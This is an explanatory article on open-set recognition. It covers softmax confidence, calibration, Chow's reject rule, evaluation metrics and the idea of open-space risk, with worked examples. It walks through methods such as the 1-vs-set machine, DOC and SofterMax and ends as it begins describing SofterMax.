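# Rejecting unknown classes with softened softmax confidence: open-set recognition and open-space risk

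## How a classifier can decline to name a class

Open-set recognition is the task of sorting inputs into a fixed list of classes while rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. An ordinary classifier only sorts, so one trained on labelled examples of cats, dogs and horses assigns one of those three labels to every input, even a picture of a fox or a staircase. Classes with labelled training examples are called known classes, and those that appear only after training are called unknown classes. In *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition*, Zhang, Liu and Suen (2020) imagine a system that reads handwritten digits perfectly but confidently labels a picture of an apple as a 6.

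Some remedies, such as Lin and Xu's SofterMax, work on the classifier's output probabilities without changing the trained network. SofterMax makes the probabilities more even, sets a strict threshold for each known class and rejects any input that falls below the threshold. Lin and Xu justify the strict thresholds by open-space risk, roughly the risk of assigning a known class to regions where no training data lie. Whether this can work depends on what information the output probabilities contain.

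### From input to label

A neural network handles an image in stages. Its layers turn the pixels into a vector of internal numbers, the features, and a last layer combines the features into one raw score for each known class. These raw scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities: with K known classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

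p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

and the label is the class with the largest p_k.

Suppose a picture yields logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for horse. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. These sum to one, apart from rounding, because the denominator is the sum of the numerators and has no term for "none of these". Lowering the probability of cat therefore raises that of dog or horse, and the highest of the three is always at least one third.

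Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits and keeps only the differences between them. Subtracting 8 from each logit gives −4, −6 and −7. Every exponential shrinks by the same factor, which cancels, so the probabilities are still 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A picture that scores badly for all three animals can therefore get exactly the same probabilities as a picture that scores well for one.

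A temperature, written T, changes how strongly those differences count. It divides each logit before softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 2 the example's probabilities become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, at T = 10 they are 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29, and as T grows without limit each approaches one third. A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved that raising the temperature always raises the uncertainty of a classifier's output, as measured by entropy and in other ways. They also proved that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes the predicted label, which is "cat" in the example.

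### Confidence and calibration

Confidence here means the largest softmax probability for an input. The simplest way to let a classifier decline is to set a confidence threshold and reject any input that falls below it. Raising the threshold reduces errors but rejects more inputs. The effect of a given threshold depends on the temperature T. The cat picture passes a threshold of 0.8 at T = 1 but fails it at T = 2, even though its label is the same.

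One would like the number 0.8 to mean something by itself. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its actual rate of correct answers. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin B_m by its size:

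ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |accuracy(B_m) − average confidence(B_m)|

*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) calculates the expected calibration error for nine predictions using five confidence bins. Two predictions fall between 0.4 and 0.6. One is correct and their average confidence is 0.545, a gap of 0.045. Four fall between 0.6 and 0.8, with an accuracy of 0.75 and an average confidence of 0.6875, a gap of 0.0625. Three are above 0.8. Two of these are correct and their average confidence is 0.867, a gap of 0.2. The sum of the gaps, each weighted by its bin's share of the predictions, is 0.104.

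That figure depends on how the predictions are binned. With ten bins, the same nine predictions give 0.176, or 0.236 if the one prediction at exactly 0.70 goes into the bin above instead of the bin below. Nine predictions are very few, but larger samples do not remove the problem. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes binned estimates in general as biased and highly sensitive to such choices.

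Temperature was introduced to this literature to correct miscalibration, with T fitted on labelled examples held back from training. Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day were overconfident, and that a single temperature cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of one 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that recent image classifiers are instead underconfident on familiar data. Temperature scaling still helped there, cutting ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%, but on badly corrupted images it made the calibration of EVA, another recent network, worse.

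Those corrupted images still showed known classes. Unknown classes are harder because every available label is wrong. Confidence would have to be zero to match the rate of correct answers, but the highest of three softmax probabilities is always at least a third. Calibration describes how the classifier behaves on known classes, so good calibration is no evidence that its confidence will be accurate on foxes.

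Calibration does not guarantee that a classifier's confidence can separate inputs it should accept from inputs it should reject. Pavlovic describes a classifier that labels every picture "cat" with confidence 0.7, on data where 70% of the pictures are cats. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but because every picture gets the same confidence, a threshold can only accept all of them or reject all of them.

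### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a classifier to decline. Ambiguity rejection is for inputs where the classifier cannot reliably pick the right label from its list, typically because known classes overlap, as when a blurred photo could show a cat or a dog. Novelty rejection is for inputs too unlike anything in the training data, such as a photo of a fox given to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. Even if the photo is sharp, none of the classifier's labels is correct.

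Research on ambiguous inputs is often called selective classification. Two other fields deal with unfamiliar inputs, and the distinction between them is mostly a matter of convention. Open-set recognition requires the classifier to label known classes correctly and reject unknown ones. Out-of-distribution detection aims to detect inputs drawn from a different source than the training data, including inputs from unknown classes. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the two fields address the same problem for ordinary classification.

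However, the two fields usually run different tests. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset by class, such as by training on six of the ten handwritten digits and treating the other four as unknown. Out-of-distribution researchers usually treat one whole dataset as known and another as unknown, such as photographs of house numbers for a classifier trained on animals and vehicles. An unseen digit resembles the known digits much more than a house number resembles an animal or a vehicle, so results from one kind of test may not carry over to the other. Yang and colleagues also note that open-set researchers discourage the use of extra training data, whereas some out-of-distribution methods train on collected outliers.

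### Chow's rule

For ambiguous inputs there is a best possible rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. Charge 1 for a wrong label, nothing for a correct one, and a fixed cost c, between 0 and 1, for a rejection. Let p_max be the true probability of the likeliest class given the input. Naming that class costs 1 − p_max on average, and naming any other class costs at least as much. Rejecting costs c. The cheaper choice is therefore to reject exactly when

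p_max < 1 − c

and since this settles each input separately, no other rule has a lower average cost. If a rejection costs a fifth as much as an error, the threshold is 0.8. The rule needs surprisingly little: as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so long as it lies on the correct side of 0.8.

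Chow's rule assumes true probabilities, but a network supplies only estimates, so calibration matters. If a network is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.84, a threshold of 0.8 accepts inputs that it should reject.

Better probability estimates do not help when a class is missing from the classifier's list. Suppose foxes exist in the world but not in the training data, and an input's true probabilities are 0.45 cat, 0.03 dog, 0.02 horse and 0.50 fox. Training data without foxes can teach a classifier only the proportions among the other three classes. Even a perfect classifier therefore outputs their probabilities divided by 0.50, the share that is not fox, which gives 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. It gives the same output for an input that is very likely a fox, with probabilities of 0.09 cat, 0.006 dog, 0.004 horse and 0.90 fox, and for an input that cannot be a fox, with probabilities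 of 0.90 cat, 0.06 dog and 0.04 horse. Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8 accepts all three inputs.

When one class is missing, the best rule for catching it rejects an input if the probability of that class is high enough. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) proved that for any threshold on confidence, there are class probabilities for which the threshold disagrees with this rule. Their analysis also shows that confidence can rise as the missing class becomes more likely. For example, if the true probability of cat stays at 0.45 while that of fox, the missing class, rises from 0 to 0.50 at the expense of dog and horse, the classifier's confidence in cat rises from 0.45 to 0.90.

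The highest class probability, p_max, does not measure how common an input is among the known classes relative to how common it is among unknown inputs. Narasimhan and colleagues derive a best rule for rejecting both ambiguous inputs and inputs from unknown classes, and it uses both this ratio and p_max. An ordinary classifier estimates only the probability of each class given the input, and Hendrickx and colleagues conclude that such a model supports ambiguity rejection but not novelty rejection.

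That conclusion is too strong as a claim about practice, because the theorem shows only that bad cases exist, not that they are common. Trained networks are also imperfect estimators and may happen to give lower confidence to unfamiliar inputs, so one has to measure whether they do.

### Measuring rejection

Three measures recur in this literature, and an invented test shows how they differ. A classifier with two known classes, cat and dog, receives 50 cats, 50 dogs and 50 foxes. It labels every cat and dog correctly and labels every fox a dog. The table shows the number of inputs at each level of confidence.

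| Confidence | Cats | Dogs | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 40 | 30 | 5 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Below 0.70 | 1 | 4 | 20 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random known input gets a higher score than a random unknown one, with ties counting half. The test has 100 × 50 = 5,000 such pairs. The known input is in a higher row in 3,850 of them, and the two inputs share a row in 800. The AUROC is therefore (3,850 + 400) / 5,000 = 0.85. Scores unrelated to whether an input is known would give 0.5.

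FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of known inputs. In the table, that threshold is 0.70, which accepts 95 of the 100 cats and dogs and 30 of the 50 foxes. FPR95 is 60%, which is high despite an AUROC of 0.85.

Macro-F1 is calculated at a chosen threshold, say 0.85, and treats "unknown" as one more class, which the classifier assigns by rejecting an input. For each class, F1 combines precision (the fraction of inputs given the label that belong to the class) and recall (the fraction of inputs in the class that get the label). It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct uses of the label, FP the number of wrong uses, and FN the number of inputs that should have had the label but did not. At this threshold, cats score 0.98, dogs score 0.75 because 20 foxes are labeled as dogs, and the unknown class scores 0.67. Macro-F1 is the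 unweighted average of these scores, 0.80. It falls to 0.75 at a threshold of 0.70 and to 0.77 at a threshold of 0.95.

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so it stays at 0.85 at every threshold and under any rescaling that keeps the scores in order. FPR95 also depends only on the ranking, measured at a single point set by the known inputs, so it does not show how well a method's own threshold was chosen. Macro-F1 reflects both that choice and the labels the classifier assigns. It also depends on how many unknown inputs the test contains. With 500 foxes in the same proportions, macro-F1 at the 0.85 threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.67, while AUROC and FPR95 stay the same.

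*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made softmax confidence a standard baseline. In one experiment, a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. That is far too high for inputs that contain no digit, but most real digits scored higher still, so confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 90%. In an open-set test, a text classifier was trained on 15 newsgroup topics and tested on 5 others from the same collection. Its average confidence on the held-out topics was lower, at 65%, but the AUROC was only 75%. Confidence therefore carried some information about unknown classes, but its average level on unknown inputs was a poor guide to how well it separated them from known ones.

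## What open-space risk is and how it is measured

Lin and Xu defend SofterMax's strict thresholds using open-space risk, an idea that began with much simpler classifiers. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues pointed out that common classifiers assign known labels to points arbitrarily far from any training example. They proposed open-space risk to measure how much a classifier does this.

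### Why a linear classifier claims a half-space

They started with the linear support vector machine, or SVM, which separates two groups of examples with a flat boundary. Each input is a vector x of d features, and the SVM computes its score, w · x + b, using weights w and a bias b learned in training. An SVM trained to recognize dogs accepts an input as a dog when the score is positive. The boundary, where the score is zero, is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. Among the boundaries that separate the training dogs from the other examples, the SVM picks the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest examples on either side.

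The accepted region is the half-space on one side of that boundary, and it extends without limit. The score rises with distance from the boundary in the direction of w, so the highest-scoring points lie far beyond any dog in the training data. In an illustration by Scheirer and colleagues, the training data contain dogs, frogs and birds, and a raccoon falls on the dogs' side of the boundary. The margin controls the gap between dogs and the other training classes, but nothing limits how far the "dog" region extends in other directions.

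### The definition

Ideally, training would minimise a classifier's expected loss over all the inputs it will receive. That requires the joint probability distribution of inputs and labels, which is unknown, so training instead minimises the error on the training examples, called the empirical risk. Scheirer and colleagues argued that we also know where the training examples lie, and that far from them, in open space, there is no good basis for assigning a known class.

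To turn this into a number, they used the principle of indifference, which gives alternatives equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. In open space, that makes every label, known or unknown, equally likely at every point. But a probability distribution can't be constant over an infinite space, because its total must be 1 and a constant density would add up to either zero or infinity. They therefore placed the training examples and the open space inside a large ball, S_o, and made probability proportional to volume within it.

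Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier accepts x as the class of interest and 0 elsewhere, and let O be the open space inside the ball. Open-space risk is then

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_{S_o} f(x) dx

The numerator is the volume of the part of the accepted region that lies in open space, and the denominator is the volume of the whole accepted region. A value of 0 means that the classifier accepts nothing far from its training examples, and a value near 1 means that almost everything it accepts is far from them. The measure depends on what counts as far. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) draws a ball of radius r around each training example and counts the rest of S_o as open space. For several known classes, *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) applies the same fraction to the region that the classifier accepts as any of them.

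A classifier could bring this risk to zero by accepting only a sliver of space around a single example. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as choosing the f that minimises

R_O(f) + λ · R_E(f)

where R_E is the empirical risk and λ sets its weight. For R_E they preferred the inverse of F1, which they call the F-measure. They also allowed hard limits, such as a maximum rate of false acceptances. According to *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), this trade-off still largely motivates the field's methods.

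### An example on a line

With a single feature, volume is length. Suppose the known data fill the interval from 2 to 4, the reference region runs from −10 to 10, and everything outside that interval counts as open space.

A linear classifier that accepts everything above 1 covers the stretch from 1 to 10 inside the reference region, a length of 9. The known data take up 2 of this and the other 7 are open space, so the risk is 7/9, or 0.78. A classifier that accepts only 1.5 to 4.5 covers a length of 3, of which 1 is open space, so its risk is 1/3. Both accept all the known data, so if they do equally well on the other training examples, the objective favours the second classifier.

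Widening the reference region to run from −100 to 100 increases the half-line's accepted length to 99, of which 97 is open space. Its risk therefore rises to 97/99, or about 0.98. The interval's risk is still 1/3.

The half-space's risk approaches 1 much faster with more features. Scheirer and colleagues put the training data in a ball of radius r_y inside a reference ball of radius r_o, and found that the risk of a half-space is about 1 − (r_y/r_o)^d, where d is the number of features. If the reference ball has twice the radius of the training ball, the risk is about 0.5 for one feature, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten. One of their image descriptions had 3,780 features.

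### The 1-vs-set machine

The 1-vs-set machine reduces open-space risk by adding a second hyperplane parallel to the first, on the far side of the class's training examples. It accepts only inputs between the two, so it rejects a raccoon that lies beyond the dogs. The accepted region is a slab, or an interval in one dimension.

Training begins with an ordinary linear SVM. The procedure scores every training example and places the two planes so that they just enclose the examples of the class. It then moves the planes from one example's score to the next, looking for a lower total risk, and finally adjusts them using two user-chosen settings.

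The procedure replaces the ratio of volumes, which may be intractable, with a substitute based on the slab's width. If t is that width divided by the width needed to hold all the class's examples, the main part of the substitute is t + 1/t. The first term penalises a slab that is too wide, and the second penalises one that is too narrow. The sum is smallest, at 2, when the slab is exactly the width needed, and rises to 2.5 when the slab is twice or half that width.

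The slab is a sensible substitute, but the argument for it does not fit the definition of open-space risk. Scheirer and colleagues conclude that the slab's risk is zero because a slab of fixed thickness fills a vanishing share of a ball as the ball grows. But their definition divides by the volume of the accepted region, not of the whole ball, so the slab's risk approaches 1, just as the half-space's does. In two dimensions, suppose a strip of width 1 runs through the centre of a disc of radius 10, and known data fill a 1-by-1 square of the strip. The strip covers about 6% of the disc, but about 95% of the strip is open space. At a radius of 100, the strip covers 0.6% of the disc, and 99.5% of the strip is open space. The slab accepts far less volume than the half-space, which is a real advantage, but the ratio barely reflects it.

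The second plane helped in experiments. Scheirer and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs from the Caltech 256 collection and took the negative test images from another collection, ImageNet. In a test with 88 classes, they trained each classifier on 70 images of its own class and 14 from each of five others, then tested it on 30 images of its class and 435 others. A harder test had 212 classes and 6,330 negative images for each classifier. Across both tests and two kinds of image features, the 1-vs-set machines had significantly higher F-measures than ordinary linear SVMs in all but one comparison.

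Another test varied how many other classes the classifiers saw in training. With only three other classes, the 1-vs-set machine made 8,129 fewer false acceptances than a linear SVM and 10,377 fewer than an SVM with a curved boundary. If this test, like the main ones, made five passes through the 88 classes, it involved 191,400 negative images, and the reduction of 8,129 is about 4% of them.

In a face-recognition test, Scheirer and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise 12 people. When only those 12 appeared, the 1-vs-set machine and the ordinary SVM did about equally well. As they added up to 82 strangers, the 1-vs-set machine was significantly better at every step. These results support limiting the accepted region on its far side. They provide less evidence about the ratio of volumes, which the machine did not minimise.

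### Openness

Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how open a test is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

The target classes are those that the classifier must identify. Suppose a test contains 20 classes, of which 5 are known, and the classifier must identify all 5. Openness is then 1 − √(2 × 5 / (20 + 5)), or about 37%. If all 20 classes were known, it would be zero. The square root makes openness grow more gradually; without it, openness in this example would be 60%.

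The formula is flawed because it can give a negative openness, as Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) point out in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*. With 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 testing classes, openness is about −5%. They replace the number of target classes in the denominator with the number of training classes, which gives 11%. The two versions agree in the example with 5 known classes out of 20 because the target classes there are the same as the training classes.

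Published openness values also depend on how researchers count target classes. Scheirer and colleagues report an openness of 82% for their test with three other training classes. The formula gives that figure if all 88 classes count as targets, but each classifier had only one target, which gives 74%.

Openness is also a poor guide to difficulty, since it depends only on the number of classes. With 5 dog breeds as the known classes and 15 unknown classes, openness is 37% whether the unknown classes are other breeds or kinds of truck.

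### A ball around each class

A slab extends infinitely between its two planes, so Fei and Liu (2016), in *Breaking the Closed World Assumption in Text Classification*, called its open-space risk infinite. Strictly, only the accepted volume is infinite, since the risk is a ratio that cannot exceed 1. Fei and Liu proposed accepting a document into a class only if it lies within some radius of the class's centre, and rejecting it if it lies outside the radius of every class.

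They set the radius indirectly, by training an SVM for each class to separate it from the other known classes. The SVM's inputs were ten measures of a document's similarity to the centre of the class, five using single words and five using pairs of adjacent words. A cut-off on similarity to a centre corresponds roughly to a ball in the original feature space. They converted the SVMs' scores to probabilities and rejected a document if its highest probability was below 0.5. The method assumes that each class spreads out equally in all directions from its centre.

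Fei and Liu tested the ball method on Amazon reviews of 50 kinds of product and on posts from 20 newsgroups. In each test, they treated about a quarter, half or three quarters of the classes as known. The ball method had the highest macro-F1 of ten methods in 17 of 21 settings. The table shows results for four of these settings, alongside those of an ordinary linear SVM that also rejects below a probability of 0.5.

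| Test | Ball method | 1-vs-set machine | Ordinary linear SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 25 of 50 classes known | 0.615 | 0.483 | 0.533 |
| Amazon, 10 of 20 classes known | 0.695 | 0.560 | 0.610 |
| Newsgroups, 10 of 20 classes known | 0.701 | 0.557 | 0.683 |
| Newsgroups, 2 of 10 classes known | 0.417 | 0.678 | 0.246 |

The ordinary SVM accepts unbounded half-spaces even with its threshold, yet it beat the 1-vs-set machine in 15 of the 21 settings, so cutting away open space did not reliably improve the results. Fei and Liu ran the 1-vs-set machine with its default settings, which its inventors had chosen for images, and it might have done better with others.

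The last row shows a weakness of the ball method. It learns a class's radius from the distance to the other known classes, so with only two known classes, the results depend heavily on which two they are. The method rejected only 17% of the documents from unknown classes when one known newsgroup was about the X Window computer system and the other was about motorcycles, but 51% when Fei and Liu replaced motorcycles with Microsoft Windows. The balls were finite in both cases, but they were much too large when motorcycles was the other class.

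Some SVMs with curved boundaries also accept a bounded region. A common kind scores an input by its similarity to the training examples, plus a bias b. Far from all the examples, the similarities fall to zero, leaving only b. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016) proved in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* that the accepted open space is bounded exactly when b is negative. Ordinary training can produce either sign, so they designed a version that can guarantee a negative b. Other researchers required the score to fall with distance from known data, a condition called compact abating probability. The OpenMax method applied the idea to deep networks.

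### Objections to the definition

The user decides what "far" means in this definition. In the example on a line, only the stretch from 2 to 4 counted as known. If points within 0.5 of the known data also count as known, the interval's risk falls from 1/3 to zero and the half-line's from 7/9 to 6/9. If that distance is 1, the half-line's risk is 5/9.

In many dimensions, the ratio becomes extremely sensitive to this choice. Suppose the known data fill a ball and a classifier accepts a ball with a radius 10% larger. With d features, its risk is 1 − 1/1.1^d, which is 9% for one feature but 99.99% for a hundred. By this measure, a small tolerance around the data is almost as bad as accepting a whole half-space. Removing the tolerance does not solve the problem. Bendale and Boult proved that for a broad family of classifiers some threshold brings the risk to zero, but warned that it may leave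 "minimal or no generalization ability".

The definition also doesn't specify the space in which to measure volume. One can use pixels, a network's features or its outputs, and the choice changes the result. For example, if the feature x on the line is replaced with its cube, the half-line classifier still accepts the same inputs, but its accepted stretch now runs from 1 to 1,000 and the known data run from 8 to 64. Its risk rises from 0.78 to 0.94. Philosophers call this problem with the principle of indifference Bertrand's paradox. Treating all values of a quantity as equally likely is not the same as treating all values of its cube as equally likely.

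Bendale and Boult proved that if a classifier has zero open-space risk after a linear transformation, even one that discards dimensions, it also has zero risk in the original space. If its risk in the transformed space is above zero, however, the risk in the original space may grow exponentially with the number of discarded dimensions.

A linear classifier's open-space risk can be high or low depending on how open space is defined. Jang and Kim (2020), in *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition*, argue that balls around training examples suit only a few simple models. For deep networks, they measure closeness by the network's output for a class. They define open space as the part of the accepted region where the output is lower than for any training example of the class, with some allowance. If a linear classifier's threshold is the lowest score among the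 training dogs, every point it accepts scores at least as high as some training dog, so its open-space risk is zero under this definition. Under the original definition, its risk is close to 1 because it accepts a half-space.

Measured open-space risk also depends on the size of the reference region. Changing that size raised the half-line's risk from 7/9 to 97/99, although the classifier stayed the same. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) treats open space as infinite and limits it only indirectly, by training a network to keep known examples at least a set distance from examples that stand in for unknown classes. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, avoid choosing an outer radius by representing every input as a point on a sphere, which has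 a finite surface. They still have to assume that unknown classes are spread evenly over the sphere, and they separately set the probability that an input is unknown.

That assumption matters most, because volume is not the probability of meeting an unknown input. On the line, a classifier that accepts inputs from 0.5 to 4 has a risk of 0.43, while one that accepts everything above 1 has a risk of 0.78. But if all unknown inputs fall between 0.5 and 1, the lower-risk classifier accepts all of them and the other rejects them all.

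Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*, made this objection precise. They define risk by the distribution that unknown inputs actually follow, giving errors on unknown inputs a weight α and errors on known inputs a weight 1 − α. Since nobody has examples from that distribution, they substitute another, such as a uniform one, which corresponds to measuring volume. They then bound the difference between a classifier's true risk and its risk under the substitute. If the family of possible classifiers includes one that rejects everything, the bound simplifies to

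|true risk − substitute risk| ≤ α · D

where D measures how differently the two distributions can weigh disagreements between the classifier and others in its family. If unknown inputs are spread much like the substitute, D is small and volume is a good guide. If they crowd into one corner, D can be large and the bound promises little.

Fang and colleagues also proved a result that supports using volume. If the family of classifiers is rich enough to separate known from unknown inputs perfectly, and the substitute covers every place where real inputs can fall, then any classifier that is optimal under the substitute is also optimal under the true distribution. Intuitively, a classifier that accepts nothing outside the known region makes no mistakes on unknown inputs, wherever they lie. The result doesn't cover known and unknown classes that overlap, and real training sets are too small to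 reveal the exact edge of the known region.

Scheirer and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They called their ratio "only one theoretical possibility" and wrote that other definitions might be more precise, for example by accounting for how serious different errors are or how common each class is. But the frequencies and distributions of unknown classes are unknown, so a more precise definition would need more assumptions. They presented indifference as a weak assumption for someone who knows nothing about what lies in open space, and the 1-vs-set machine as only a first step.

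That is a reasonable argument for starting with the ratio, but it doesn't justify any particular value the ratio takes. A risk of 0.43 has no meaning until one chooses a space, a distance and a reference region, and even then it is not an error rate. Anyone who argues that strict thresholds reduce open-space risk therefore has to specify the space in which they measure it and give some reason to expect unknown inputs in the part the thresholds exclude.

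## The case for tightened thresholds on softened probabilities

In work on text, Shu, Xu and Liu (2017), in *DOC*, and Lin and Xu (2020), in *A Post-processing Method for Detecting Unknown Intent of Dialogue System*, measure open space on the scale of a network's output probabilities. They expect many inputs from unknown classes to get probabilities above 0.5 but below those of typical known examples. On this view, a trained classifier already has the information needed to reject such inputs, but the usual threshold of 0.5 does not use it. Stricter thresholds can use it without any examples of unknown classes and, in Lin and Xu's version, without retraining.

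Lin and Xu are concerned with voice assistants, which sort each request into a fixed list of intents, such as playing music or booking a restaurant. Users also make requests that fit none of these intents. Developers have no examples of those requests and don't know how many kinds there are, so a threshold that depends only on known classes is attractive. Huo (2025), in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, adds that thresholding doesn't change the network's design and needs no extra training data. Huo regards it as a useful baseline but not a complete solution, because a network can remain overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

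Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that confidence can help rank known inputs above unknown ones, but a ranking does not determine where to put the threshold. DOC and SofterMax offer two ways to set it.

### How DOC sets its thresholds

DOC, short for deep open classification, replaces softmax with a separate sigmoid function for each known class. A sigmoid turns one logit d into a number between 0 and 1, whatever the other logits are:

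sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

If a picture has logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and horse, its sigmoid outputs are 0.98, 0.88 and 0.73, which don't have to sum to one. Subtracting 8 from each logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but cuts the sigmoid outputs to 0.018, 0.002 and 0.001. Because DOC uses sigmoid outputs, it can give all its classes a low probability at once.

In training, every cat is a positive example for the cat sigmoid, and every dog and horse is a negative one. The loss for a picture of a cat is −log p for the cat sigmoid plus −log(1 − p) for each of the others. This pushes the cat sigmoid's output towards 1 for cats and towards 0 for the other classes, which leaves few training examples in between. Shu and colleagues expect unknown inputs to fall into that gap, and they raise the threshold for each class separately, in three steps, because a threshold of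 0.5 would accept the inputs in its upper half.

First they collect the probabilities that a class's sigmoid gives to that class's own training examples. These cannot exceed 1, so Shu and colleagues treat them as the lower half of a bell curve centred on 1. Next they create the missing half by adding, for each probability p, a mirror point at 1 + (1 − p). The mirror points are not probabilities, and their only purpose is to complete the curve. Finally they compute the standard deviation σ of all the points and set the threshold at

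t = max(0.5, 1 − 3σ)

which treats anything more than three standard deviations below 1 as an outlier.

Suppose a class has four training examples, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90. The mirror points are 1.01, 1.02, 1.05 and 1.10. The squared distances from 1 add up to 0.026 over the eight points, so σ is √(0.026 / 8), or about 0.057, and the threshold is about 0.83. An input with a probability of 0.75 passes the usual threshold but fails this one.

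DOC rejects an input if every class's sigmoid output is below that class's threshold, and otherwise picks the class with the highest probability. Taken literally, this rule can pick a class whose threshold the input did not meet. If the thresholds are 0.95 for cat and 0.60 for dog, an input with probabilities of 0.90 for cat and 0.70 for dog meets only the dog threshold, but the rule labels it a cat.

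The higher threshold reduces open-space risk on the probability scale. If probabilities from 0.90 to 1 count as known in the example, a threshold of 0.5 accepts a length of 0.5, of which 0.4 is open, so the risk is 0.8. Raising the threshold to 0.83 lowers the risk to about 0.4. But on the logit scale, the threshold only moves from 0 to about 1.6, and the accepted region has no upper limit in either case. The reduction therefore matters only if unknown inputs get middling probabilities.

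The bell curve also fits a well-trained network's outputs only roughly, because they cluster close to 1. If 100 training examples all have a probability of 0.999, the threshold is 0.997. If one of them has 0.6 instead, perhaps because somebody mislabelled it, the threshold drops to 0.88.

### Where DOC's thresholds helped

Shu and colleagues tested DOC on the same 20 newsgroups and 50 kinds of Amazon product as Fei and Liu, who had proposed the ball method. They treated a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the classes as known, trained on 60% of the documents in those classes, and averaged the results over ten random choices of known classes. They built DOC on a convolutional network, which scans a text for informative short runs of words. They compared it with methods including the ball method and OpenMax, which adjusts a softmax network's logits to add an "unknown" class. The table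 shows macro-F1 in percent.

| Test | Ball method | OpenMax | DOC with all thresholds at 0.5 | DOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups, 25% known | 59.3 | 35.7 | 75.9 | 82.3 |
| Newsgroups, 50% known | 70.1 | 59.9 | 84.0 | 85.2 |
| Newsgroups, 75% known | 72.0 | 76.2 | 87.4 | 86.2 |
| Newsgroups, all known | 85.2 | 91.9 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Amazon, 25% known | 55.7 | 41.6 | 51.1 | 61.2 |
| Amazon, 50% known | 61.5 | 57.0 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
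| Amazon, 75% known | 58.6 | 64.2 | 66.2 | 66.6 |
| Amazon, all known | 63.4 | 69.2 | 69.8 | 69.8 |

DOC beat both older methods in every setting. Part of its lead over the ball method comes from a better underlying classifier, since it was also ahead when the test set had no unknown classes. Shu and colleagues ran OpenMax with its default settings. OpenMax might have done better with tuning, but tuning requires examples of unknown classes.

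The last two columns isolate the effect of the stricter thresholds. With a quarter of the classes known, the stricter thresholds added 6.4 points on newsgroups and 10.1 on Amazon reviews, but with half known they added only 1.2 points on each. With three quarters of the newsgroups known, the plain threshold of 0.5 did 1.2 points better. About three quarters of the test documents then belong to known classes, so a strict threshold can wrongly reject many documents while there are few unknown ones to catch.

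The later paper *Open-world Learning and Application to Product Classification* (2018), by Xu, Liu and colleagues, including Shu, found the same pattern on 100 classes of Amazon product descriptions. It compared DOC with and without the fitted thresholds. With 25 known classes, the thresholds raised the original network's macro-F1 from 55.0 to 76.8, but with 75 known classes they raised it only from 87.0 to 87.9. The gains were smaller for a version of DOC built on features first trained on 1,000 other product classes, apparently because better features left less for the thresholds to correct. In that version, the thresholds added 5.7 points with 25 known classes and lowered the score by 0.4 points with 75.

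### How SofterMax works

DOC requires a network that ends in sigmoids, but most classifiers end in softmax, so an existing classifier usually needs retraining before DOC can use it. Lin and Xu designed SofterMax to avoid retraining by working with an already trained softmax classifier.

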